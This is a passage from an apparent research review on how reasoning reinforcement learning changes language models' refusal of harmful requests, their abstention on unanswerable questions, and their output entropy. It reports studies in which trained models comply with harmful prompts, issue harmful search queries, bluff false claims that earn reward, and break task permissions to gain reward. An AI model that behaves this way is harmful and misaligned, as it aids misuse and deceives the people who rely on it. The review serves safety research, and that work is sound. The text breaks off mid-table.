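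Judged by their gains in math, the reinforcement learning runs were light. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the 7B instruct model went from 77.2% to 76.2% and the 32B model from 81.6% to 82.2%. The two supervised models scored above 91%, and their accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 13.3% to more than 50%. The reinforcement learning and supervised models therefore differ in how much reasoning training they received as well as in the training method. The SimpleRL-Zoo run from Qwen2.5-7B partly addresses this problem, because it raised MATH500 accuracy from 64.6% to 78.2% and harmful compliance by only 2.6 points, but it started from a base model.

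### From under 5% to over 60%

Yong and Bach tested nine open reasoning models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT. Each model was limited to 500 thinking tokens. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, including a 2, which is for answers that give only vague guidance or are mostly unhelpful but contain one non-trivial detail.

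Five of the nine models were trained only by supervised learning on reasoning traces (three s1 models and two that DeepSeek-AI distilled from R1). Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning was trained with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and the training of a small code model is undocumented. Yong and Bach list only two models as trained by reinforcement learning alone, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL and Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. The range of 60% to 95% also covers these two. If reasoning RL produced that change, its effect was more than ten times the largest rise that Cho and colleagues measured in a safety-trained model.

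Neither model isolates the effect, though. Yong and Bach explain in a footnote that Nvidia started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek-AI had already distilled from R1. They compare Nvidia's model with Qwen2.5-Instruct, so the difference includes the effect of distillation. The larger distilled Qwen model in their test complied with at least 60% of the requests without any reinforcement learning, so Nvidia's training may have added little to compliance.

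UniReason is the more interesting case because its developers used only reinforcement learning, on 47,000 math problems. Its starting model is listed only as "Qwen3", which could mean a base model or a chat model with safety training. If the run started from a base model, the high rate mostly reflects a lack of safety training, as with R1-Zero. If it started from a chat model, UniReason would be the strongest evidence so far that a task-only reward can remove most refusals, although the evidence would come from a single run.

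One model, s1.1-32B, appears in both studies. It gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts in the evaluation by Cho and colleagues and to at least 60% in the one by Yong and Bach. The weights were the same, so differences in prompts, judges and settings account for the gap of at least 16 percentage points.

The low threshold probably contributes to the high rates, since Yong and Bach count vague answers that Cho and colleagues' classifier doesn't. But it's unlikely to be the main cause. Among 102 responses by s1.1-7B in which the model's reasoning had justified complying instead of refusing, about 90% scored a 3, which requires an accurate outline with some specific details. The effect of the 500-token limit is harder to guess. A model that would normally write thousands of tokens has to answer from unfinished reasoning, and the missing part could have led to a refusal or to a more detailed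 harmful answer.

Both studies find that supervised training can greatly increase harmful compliance. It doesn't take much data. The s1.1 models were trained on about 1,000 traces, yet s1.1-32B gave more harmful answers than OpenThinker-32B, which was trained on 114,000. Yong and Bach measured a harmful compliance rate of 80.2% for s1.1-7B, and 4.9% when they repeated its training with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety policies.

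*GR-SAP* (2026) reports that supervised training on GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of math problems, made all four models tested increasingly harmful. Cho and colleagues drew their reinforcement learning problems from the same sources, so math as a subject does not explain the difference between the two methods.

### Other runs from safety-trained models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with supervised training, starting from the same four instruct models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following checkable instructions, answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, or solving Countdown arithmetic puzzles. The GRPO runs used a task-only reward. The supervised runs used correct responses written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so they are a form of distillation. The researchers then measured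 the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, MATH, and two safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

Supervised training on Countdown lowered this average by 36.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while GRPO raised it by 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised training lowered it by 29.2 points and GRPO raised it by 0.3. GRPO did not lower Llama's average even though it improved the model's Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points, compared with 25.5 for supervised training. The largest drop after GRPO for either model was 3.4 points, when Llama was trained on following instructions.

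An average that mixes safety with ability can hide a moderate loss of refusal. For example, if Qwen's accuracy had fallen by 5 points on each of the two safety sets, gains of about 4 points on each of the three other sets would have produced the same average. But a collapse like the one Yong and Bach report would be very difficult to hide this way.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Supervised training still caused considerable forgetting when it used correct responses that the starting model had generated in a single batch beforehand. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data. This is broadly consistent with the earlier calculation that GRPO, unlike supervised training, hardly reinforces openings that the model rarely produces.

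### Search agents

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used reinforcement learning to train models to use a search engine while reasoning about factual questions. They trained three Qwen2.5 instruct models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A correct answer in the right format earned 1.0. A wrong answer earned up to 0.3, depending on its format and on whether the search had found the right answer. The reward did not include safety, and the KL coefficient was 0.001.

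The trained models refused plain harmful requests about as strongly as the starting models did. The researchers scored the strength of each refusal from 1 to 5 and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. After training, the average score rose from 91.8 to 92.5 for Qwen and from 96.2 to 97.1 for Llama. When asked how to launder money, the trained Qwen model searched for the consequences of money laundering. The trained Llama model's searches were less safe. It sent harmful queries to the web 57.1% of the time, even though its replies still scored as refusals.

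The result changed when the model searched before it had a chance to refuse. Yang and colleagues triggered this either by telling the model to begin its response with a search or by writing the opening of the response themselves. The trained models then sent a series of queries that closely followed the harmful request. Their scores for the safety of the queries fell by up to 69.6%, and their refusal scores by up to 23.8%. The starting models also became less safe under the same trigger, but by less. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on the factual questions rose while the safety of triggered searches fell.

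A plausible explanation is that the reward favors queries that restate the question, because they tend to find the answer. When the request is harmful, restating it produces a harmful query. On a plain request, the model declines or changes the subject before this habit can affect its response. A before-and-after test that used only plain requests would therefore have found no damage here.

Each of the study's 16 configurations had only one training run, and the judge sometimes wrongly counted a reworded search query as a refusal, which inflates the refusal scores. Even so, the direction of the effect was the same across model families, sizes and algorithms.

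*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a larger loss for a different kind of restraint, staying within the permissions given for a task. With restricted permissions, the starting model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. After training with a task reward, this fell to 25.0%, and with a penalty for violations it rose to 91.7%. Breaking a rule could earn reward directly in these tasks, so they correspond to the harmful question inside the training set and provide little evidence about whether math training affects refusal elsewhere.

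### What could reconcile the results

When a run clearly starts from a safety-trained model and uses a task-only reward, the measured change on plain harmful requests is small, from about zero in the search agents to 4 points in Cho and colleagues' 32B model. UniReason may be the one exception. Several differences between the studies could explain why the reported changes range from a decrease to an increase of more than 55 points.

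The starting model's compliance rate explains the decreases. A model that complies with 60% of harmful requests has plenty of room to improve, but one that complies with under 5% can change much only by getting worse. Because the starting rates differ, changes are easier to compare in log-odds, the scale used for the toy model in the previous section. The 32B model's rise on BeaverTails is a shift of about 0.5, while going from 5% to 60% is a shift of more than 3.

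Safety training may also limit how much reinforcement learning can increase harmful behavior. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) suggests that GRPO can reinforce only behavior that the model already produces consistently, so there is little harmful behavior to reinforce in a model that rarely behaves harmfully. Those experiments used simulated user feedback as the reward, and their training prompts gave the model opportunities to behave harmfully. Math problems offer no such opportunities, so the argument applies only partly to training on them.

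What the reward reinforces probably matters more than the number of training steps. The search agents changed within 200 steps, while Llama gained 60 points on Countdown with no average loss elsewhere. Longer runs than those of Cho and colleagues might still do more damage, since Nemotron, which has a high rate, comes from a project on prolonged reinforcement learning.

The KL penalty is unlikely to explain much. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with no KL penalty, and the trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Cho and colleagues trained their 32B model with a coefficient ten times as large as their 7B model's, but the 32B model's compliance with harmful requests rose more. Those two runs also differ in model size, so this is only weak evidence.

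The prompt template could matter a great deal. Cho and colleagues gave every model, before and after training, a bare prompt with no system message and began the reply with "Let's think step by step," so their starting models also had to reason before answering. If reasoning first makes refusal less likely, the template lowers refusal both before and after training, and the effect cancels out when the two are compared. Yong and Bach used the settings that each developer recommends. They compared a chat model with a reasoning model that writes a thinking block first, so their result combines the effect of new weights with the effect of the block. Both results could therefore be correct for the same model.

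Cho and colleagues tested their trained 32B model without the opening phrase and found that the template affected its harmfulness scores, but they did not repeat the test on the starting model. Running both models with and without the phrase would separate the two effects. If the thinking block is responsible, the starting model should comply much more often when it has to reason first.

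## Training experiments on unanswerable questions

Reasoning RL has a clearer effect on abstention than on refusal. After training on math with a right-or-wrong reward, models often stop saying "I don't know" almost entirely, even when a question has no answer. This is the best evidence for a disposition to attempt an answer, because researchers can change how the reward treats abstention and see whether the model's behavior changes too. It is much less clear that this disposition extends to harmful requests.

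### How a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention

In a group of eight responses to one math problem, two might be correct, five wrong and one "I don't know". A quarter of the responses are correct, as in the earlier group of 16, so each correct answer again gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the other six responses, including the abstention, gets −0.58. The advantages of the seven attempts add up to +0.58, compared with −0.58 for the abstention, so the update makes abstaining less likely.

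When every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so a problem that the model can never solve has no direct effect on abstention, even though abstaining would be most appropriate there. Training discourages abstention only through problems that the model sometimes solves. Math training sets normally contain only answerable problems, so if a trained model stops abstaining on unanswerable ones, the change has spread to prompts outside the training set.

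A penalty for wrong answers can reverse the pressure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. If a group of $n$ responses includes $k$ abstentions, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the formula that Bottman and Oblomkov derive for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives these expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\big(\lambda - p(1+\lambda)\big), \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = \frac{k}{n}\big(p(1+\lambda) - \lambda\big)$$

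Both change sign at $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. For a model that is right 70% of the time, training favors answering when the penalty $\lambda$ is below about 2.3 and abstaining when it is above. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward has $\lambda = 0$, so training favors answering whenever the model has any chance of being right. Bottman and Oblomkov note that Chow used the same comparison in 1970 to decide when a classifier should answer or abstain.

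### Math training with and without unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition math problems. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were instruct models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. PPO discourages abstaining in a similar way, because a reward of 0 for abstaining is below the estimate on any problem the model is expected to solve sometimes. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, which made abstentions more likely to appear during training.

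They also built a set of problems with no answer, called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote DeepScaleR problems by deleting a key fact, making one ambiguous, adding an unrealistic condition, referring to an object the problem never mentions, or removing the question itself. Two of the researchers checked 300 rewrites by hand and judged 87% correct. The two agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), which shows how hard it can be to tell whether a competition problem has an answer. The test set contains 246 problems that people verified.

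After ordinary training, abstention fell in all four models on all three test sets: the SUM test problems, 600 unanswerable word problems from UMWP, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. Most rates after training were close to zero. The starting rates weren't high either, so there was little room for a large drop in percentage points.

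The fall in abstention on factual questions matters most here because the models were trained only on math, yet became less willing to abstain on a different kind of question. The scoring rule may exaggerate the change, however, because a response counted as an abstention only if "I don't know" was in the answer box. A response that explained what was missing and then gave a conditional answer would not have counted.

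Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining on those. Abstaining on an answerable problem still earned 0. The table shows how often each model abstained after ordinary training and after training with this mixture.

| Starting model | UMWP word problems | SelfAware factual questions | SUM test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
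| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Training on the mixture usually lowered accuracy on answerable math by no more than 5 points. The largest drop was 10 points, on a set of only 40 problems. Models almost never abstained after ordinary training, but this can't be an unavoidable side effect of learning to reason, because the two versions of each run differ in a tenth of their data and the reward for it.

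The smallest model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but it abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions when that share rose to 30%. This is likely because it almost never abstained before training, and a larger share gave it more chances to produce an abstention that earned a reward. The two instruct models learned to abstain fastest, often within 50 steps.

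Shi and colleagues interpret the gains on SelfAware as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but the models may instead have learned to abstain on anything that isn't a solvable math problem. The test includes only the unanswerable half of SelfAware, and the answerable test sets are all math, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100%. The 99% rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is therefore consistent with both explanations. In either case, rewards on math problems greatly changed how often the model declined to answer questions of another kind.

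### Reasoning models and their counterparts

The broadest comparison is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing context, outdated information or no known answer. A judge model decides whether each response abstains, and counts partial answers and stated caveats as abstaining, as well as "I don't know". Its decisions matched human labels 88% of the time.

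The reasoning models s1.1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they started from, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct respectively. They also abstained less on math and science questions, the kind their training covered. Both models learned by distillation, so no reward penalized abstention. They may simply have imitated traces in which the teacher nearly always reached an answer.

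Tülu 3, a series of openly released models with a checkpoint after each training stage, is the better comparison for evidence about reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that post-training as a whole raised abstention above the level of the Llama 3.1 base model, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, PPO with a verifiable reward, lowered abstention. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result even though Kirichenko and colleagues defined abstention much more leniently, so Shi and colleagues' strict scoring rule is unlikely to have created the effect.

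Part of the distilled models' loss of abstention seems to arise during reasoning, as the thinking-block explanation would predict, so a learned disposition may not fully explain it. The models generally abstained less when Kirichenko and colleagues gave them a larger budget of thinking tokens, although the weights were the same. They also sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer, often after inventing the missing context.

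Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, a carefully written system prompt raised it. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before any further training, abstained on 9% of unanswerable questions with a standard prompt and on 59% when the prompt included five worked examples, at least one of which showed an abstention. A model can therefore have a low abstention rate and still be quite capable of abstaining. A fair comparison of a model before and after training has to use the same prompt for both versions, and ideally repeats the test with several prompts.

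### Changing what "I don't know" earns

If the reward causes the model to stop abstaining, changing the reward for "I don't know" should change how often the model says it, and the break-even penalty should predict the point at which the model switches between answering and abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of held-out problems and was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 2.34.

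With a penalty of a quarter of the break-even value, the model abstained on 1% of held-out problems in one run and 3% in another after 100 steps. At four times the break-even value, it abstained on at least 99% in both runs. The rule failed at a penalty of about 2.9, just above the break-even point, where the model should have abstained but still answered 94% of the problems. This happened because its accuracy improved during training and, within 40 steps, passed the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile at that penalty. In ordinary reasoning RL too, a model gains more from attempting problems as it gets better at math.

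In the two runs with the highest penalty, the model ended up abstaining even on the held-out problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it had learned when to abstain separately for each problem, it would have kept answering those. Abstention instead spread across the whole task, as one would expect of a disposition, although here the shift was toward declining. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test a penalty of zero, and the model abstained only 2% of the time before training, so there was almost no abstention for such a reward to remove.

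The researchers tested a more general version of the rule in seven conditions. These were abstention, two models that judged computer programs, and four versions of a logic task. One response earns a fixed reward $b$ without being checked, and the alternative earns $r$ if a checker accepts it, which happens with probability $p$. The rule predicts that the alternative survives training when $pr/b$ is above 1. It survived in every run with a ratio above 1. In six conditions, the researchers found ratios on both sides of the point where the alternative starts to survive. The interval between those ratios contained 1 in four conditions and lay below 1 in two. The evidence has limited precision because most endpoints rest on a single run, and for the two code models the interval ran from 0.95 to 2.

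We can also check the rule against another group's experiments. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and $a$ for abstaining, where $a$ varied between runs. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's accuracy is above $(1+a)/2$. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward corresponds to $a = -1$, because it treats abstaining the same as a wrong answer.

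In the table below, the starting accuracy is each model's accuracy before training on only the questions it chose to answer. Both the starting accuracy and the break-even accuracy are calculated from Jha and colleagues' figures and rewards.

| Model | Payoff for "I don't know" | Break-even accuracy | Starting accuracy | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 25% | 48% | 0% |
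| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 48% | 7% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 50% | 48% | 78% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | +0.3 | 65% | 48% | 100% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.5 | 25% | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 71% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 50% | 71% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B | +0.3 | 65% | 71% | 41% |

In all eight runs, the model mostly answered when its starting accuracy was above the break-even point and mostly abstained when it was below. The test set had only about 100 questions, so Granite's starting accuracy of 48% is too close to the 50% break-even point to support a firm prediction. Still, the difference between the models is hard to explain without the payoffs. When abstaining had a payoff of 0, the weaker model abstained on 78% of questions and the stronger one on 16%. Both had abstained on about 7% before training. Both stopped abstaining when the payoff was −0.5, which is more than an ordinary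 reward gives for abstaining.

On open-ended math, by contrast, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems before training, and it never abstained after reinforcement learning with a payoff of −0.25. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, since the model almost never produced an abstention that training could reinforce. When they first used supervised training to teach it to abstain on questions it had got wrong, abstention after reinforcement learning again depended on the payoff: 5% at −0.95, 44% at −0.5 and 96% at 0.

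Liang and colleagues tested the effect of the training data as well as the reward. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 supervised examples that included abstentions, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of roughly 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable problems from SUM. The final model abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions. A version trained without unanswerable problems abstained on 4.4%, but it answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 57.2% for the full version.

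This reward was harsher on abstention than an ordinary one. Saying "I don't know" to an answerable problem earned −1, while a wrong answer earned 0, so the 4.4% isn't a clean estimate of what a right-or-wrong reward would do. Liang and colleagues also ran the full mixture without this penalty. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose to 82.4%, and the model also abstained on 36.2% of the answerable ones, compared with 20.4% under the penalty. Only the payoff on answerable problems differed between these two runs, yet behavior on unanswerable problems changed too. (The relationship isn't smooth, since a penalty of 0.5 gave 63.9%.)

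Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the reward causes the model to abstain less. They don't show that the model acquires a single general tendency to finish any task, because they tested only requests for information, where abstaining means the model doesn't have an answer.

### The distinction remains inside the model

A model that stops abstaining may have lost the ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, or it may still represent the difference and answer anyway. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a similar question in their logic task, where the model received a list of facts and rules and had to say whether a goal followed from them. To encourage bluffing, they gave a reward of 0.6 for claiming that the goal followed without giving a valid proof. In ten runs, the model ended up making that claim almost every time, including when it was false.

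Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to distinguish between goals that followed and goals that didn't. They applied the same probe to the ten collapsed models without refitting it. A goal that followed still scored higher than one that didn't in 92% to 99% of random pairs, so the models still represented the distinction even though their answers no longer reflected it. But the scores of goals that didn't follow had shifted so far that the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of them.

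The experiment was about false claims rather than abstentions, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a model stops saying "I don't know". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models, which often fail to abstain on unanswerable problems even though they have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved. Refusal may work the same way, as it did in the earlier toy model, which complied more often even though its signal for harm was intact.

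### From abstention to refusal

Ordinary math training penalizes abstention directly, because a model that answers "I don't know" to a math problem loses reward. Any effect on the refusal of harmful requests has to come indirectly, through shared weights.

Even the pressure against abstention is probably weaker in most reasoning RL than in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Their prompts invited the model to say "I don't know", while a typical math prompt does not, so the model probably abstains less often to begin with. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's formula for the push on a response's opening, a model that abstains in 20% of its samples is pushed toward attempting an answer about eight times as strongly as one that abstains in 2%, if attempts succeed equally often.

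The change in abstention might carry over to refusal of harmful requests to some extent, because it wasn't confined to math. Abstention on factual questions also fell with ordinary training and rose with the 10% mixture. Abstaining and refusing are also similar in that both decline to supply what the user asked for. But safety training ties refusal to the harmfulness of a request, and a missing fact in a word problem doesn't signal harm. Whether the two behaviors depend on the same internal direction is a separate question that requires measuring activations.

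None of the abstention experiments described here also tested their checkpoints on harmful requests, so the prediction that abstention and refusal rise and fall together is untested in the models with the strongest evidence for a disposition. Testing it would require no new training, because Shi and colleagues' versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already differ in how often they abstain, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints from before and after the final stage are public.

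Such a test would need to score "I don't know" separately from refusal. A model trained with unanswerable problems may give that reply to a request for help with identity theft, and most judges would correctly score it as harmless. The harmful-compliance rate would then fall even though the model had not started refusing again. Including harmless factual questions would show whether the model had become more likely to abstain on everything outside math.

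Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math, so their results can be roughly compared with Shi and colleagues'. In Shi and colleagues' run, abstention on word problems fell from 30% to 8%, a shift of about 1.6 in log-odds. In Cho and colleagues' run, harmful compliance rose from 14.5% to 16.9%, a shift of about 0.2. If refusal had fallen as much as abstention in log-odds, harmful compliance would have reached about 46%.

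The two runs used different algorithms and problems, and Cho and colleagues' model did not improve at math, so it may have changed less overall. Yang and colleagues' search agents provide similar evidence, since they still refused plain harmful requests about as strongly as before training. A tendency to attempt answers could still affect refusal, but its effect appears to be much smaller on plain harmful requests than on questions that resemble the training problems.

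## Measurements of entropy and output variety

Entropy collapse, in which a model's output loses variety, could reduce refusals even without an attempt disposition. Researchers have measured this loss in detail on math problems. It is much less clear whether the loss extends to harmful requests, and whether it would make refusals rarer or more common.

### Why entropy falls

Policy entropy measures how unpredictable a model's next token is. If $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the entropy at that point is

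$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $a$. The entropy is zero when the model always writes the same token and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over the tokens of sampled responses to training prompts. An average of 0.25 is roughly what a model would have if it chose among 1.3 equally likely tokens at every position.

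Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models on math and code with no KL penalty. Entropy fell to nearly zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Entropy can fall even faster. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at about 0.25 and dropped sharply within 50 steps.

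An invented example shows how an update can lower entropy. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 60% of its responses, by checking cases in 30% and by geometry in 10%. Algebra succeeds 50% of the time and the other two succeed 30% of the time, so algebra has a positive average advantage and the others have a negative one. Algebra is also the most common approach, so it contributes the most samples to the update. If the update raises algebra's share to 77%, the entropy over the three approaches falls from 0.90 to 0.69. If geometry had been the most successful approach instead, an update of the same size would have raised the entropy slightly, to 0.95.

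Cui and colleagues' formula covers the general case. For a policy gradient step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta \mathcal{H}(s) \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big(\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),\ \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when likely choices also tend to have high advantages. This is usually the case in math, because a pretrained model already gives correct solutions more probability than incorrect ones. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance between likelihood and advantage stayed positive throughout and was higher on easier problems.

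Later work supports the formula's predictions of whether entropy will rise or fall more than its estimates of how much. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the formula's estimates with the actual changes in token-level entropy in three models and found correlations of 0.05 or less. The paper's own estimate, which also accounts for clipping and the current entropy, had a correlation of about 0.4. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) found that a covariance approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighboring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs.

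Hao and colleagues show that entropy falls when training rewards a likely token or penalizes an unlikely one, and rises when it rewards an unlikely token or penalizes a likely one. Most sampled tokens are likely, so rewards mostly lower entropy and penalties mostly raise it. Entropy collapsed quickly when they trained only on correct responses and stayed high when they trained only on incorrect ones.

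### Training settings that change the decline

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these settings. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems and found that three settings had a large effect on entropy.

The first cause of the entropy collapse was clipping. GRPO normally stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the responses were generated. Unlikely tokens reach this limit most easily, so clipping removes many of the updates that would raise entropy. Raising the limit to 28% stopped the collapse and increased entropy during training. Widening the lower limit by the same amount made the collapse worse, because it allowed training to suppress unlikely tokens further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in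 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that clipping shifts entropy even when the rewards are random, so entropy can fall for reasons other than learning the task.

Entropy also fell further when the algorithm reused each batch of responses for more weight updates. Jin and colleagues measured a final entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Less diverse training data lowered entropy too. A run on 616 problems from a few similar clusters ended at 0.024, although its average math accuracy was about the same as after training on the full set.

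Several methods keep entropy up. The simplest adds a bonus for entropy to the training objective. Jin and colleagues applied this bonus only when entropy fell below its level before training, about 0.37. Accuracy on competition problems still rose, so learning math doesn't require a loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues instead weaken the updates from the few tokens with the highest covariance, either by leaving some of those tokens out of the update (Clip-Cov) or by applying a KL penalty to them (KL-Cov). According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for an open-source training library, once entropy under plain GRPO had leveled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. Xu and colleagues rescale the updates so that those expected to raise entropy balance those expected to lower it.

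These methods were developed to improve reasoning, and they can fail. In one run by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, and the model began writing until it reached the length limit. Researchers testing refusal would have to score such output separately.

### From math problems to other prompts

Text becomes less varied as entropy falls. Jin and colleagues measured variety as the share of distinct word sequences in responses to competition problems, and this share had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with entropy during training. Calibration also worsened after GRPO. The model gave higher probabilities to both correct and incorrect responses, and the gap between those probabilities narrowed.

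But these measurements are on math, and the covariance formula can't extend them to harmful requests because, like Cho and colleagues' theorem, it assumes that prompts don't share weights.

The best evidence that the narrowing extends beyond the training task comes from Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on grade-school math and tracked its responses to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Entropy on GPQA fell substantially. Single-attempt accuracy rose, but the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts ended below the starting model's. Across three instruct models, the success rates within 16 and within 32 attempts both fell below the starting model's in 15 of 18 comparisons.

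But science questions are still problems to solve, and the effect may weaken as prompts become less like math. Jin and colleagues also measured the entropy of the prompt text, meaning how unpredictable it was to the model. This entropy fell less on IF-Eval than on competition math. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit.

Their results on IF-Eval also show why entropy on math is a poor guide to variety elsewhere.

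| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final entropy on math | IF-Eval, single attempt | IF-Eval, at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 22.7% | 80.5% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 30.2% | 72.9% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 29.8% | 70.4% |
| Entropy bonus, starting level as target | 0.309 | 29.7% | 69.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 31.4% | 66.2% |
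| No tokens with positive advantage | 0.884 | 33.7% | 62.1% |

After every kind of training, the model could follow fewer instructions at least once in 64 attempts, and the drop was largest in the two runs with the highest entropy on math. These appear to be single runs, and this measure captures variety only when it helps the model succeed. Still, developers can't conclude from high entropy in the training logs that the model has kept its less common behaviors on other prompts.

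Average token entropy has a further weakness as a measure of refusal. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of a complete response into uncertainty about whether it will be correct and variety within the correct and incorrect responses. The same identity holds for refusing and complying. If the model refuses prompt $x$ with probability $\rho$, the entropy of the complete response $Y$ is

$$H(Y \mid x) = h(\rho) + \rho\, H(Y \mid \text{refuse}, x) + (1-\rho)\, H(Y \mid \text{comply}, x)$$

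where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of the choice between refusing and complying. That term is at most 0.69. A response of 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.25 has a total of about 125, so the choice accounts for less than 1% of it. Token entropy could collapse while the refusal rate stayed the same, or the refusal rate could go from 50% to zero with hardly any visible change in token entropy.

### Refusal as a minority response

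The entropy explanation for lost refusals assumes that the model refuses a prompt in less than half of its samples. If math training also sharpens the model's output on that prompt, the majority response becomes more common and the refusals disappear.

We can represent sharpening by squaring the probabilities of refusing and complying, then rescaling them to sum to 1. A refusal rate of 30% becomes $0.09/(0.09+0.49) \approx 16\%$, while a rate of 90% becomes $0.81/(0.81+0.01) \approx 99\%$. Squaring doubles the log-odds, so it moves every rate away from 50%. An attempt disposition would more plausibly lower the log-odds of refusal by a similar amount on every harmful prompt, as in the earlier toy model, where the shift was 0.9.

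| Refusal rate before training | After sharpening | After a uniform shift toward attempting |
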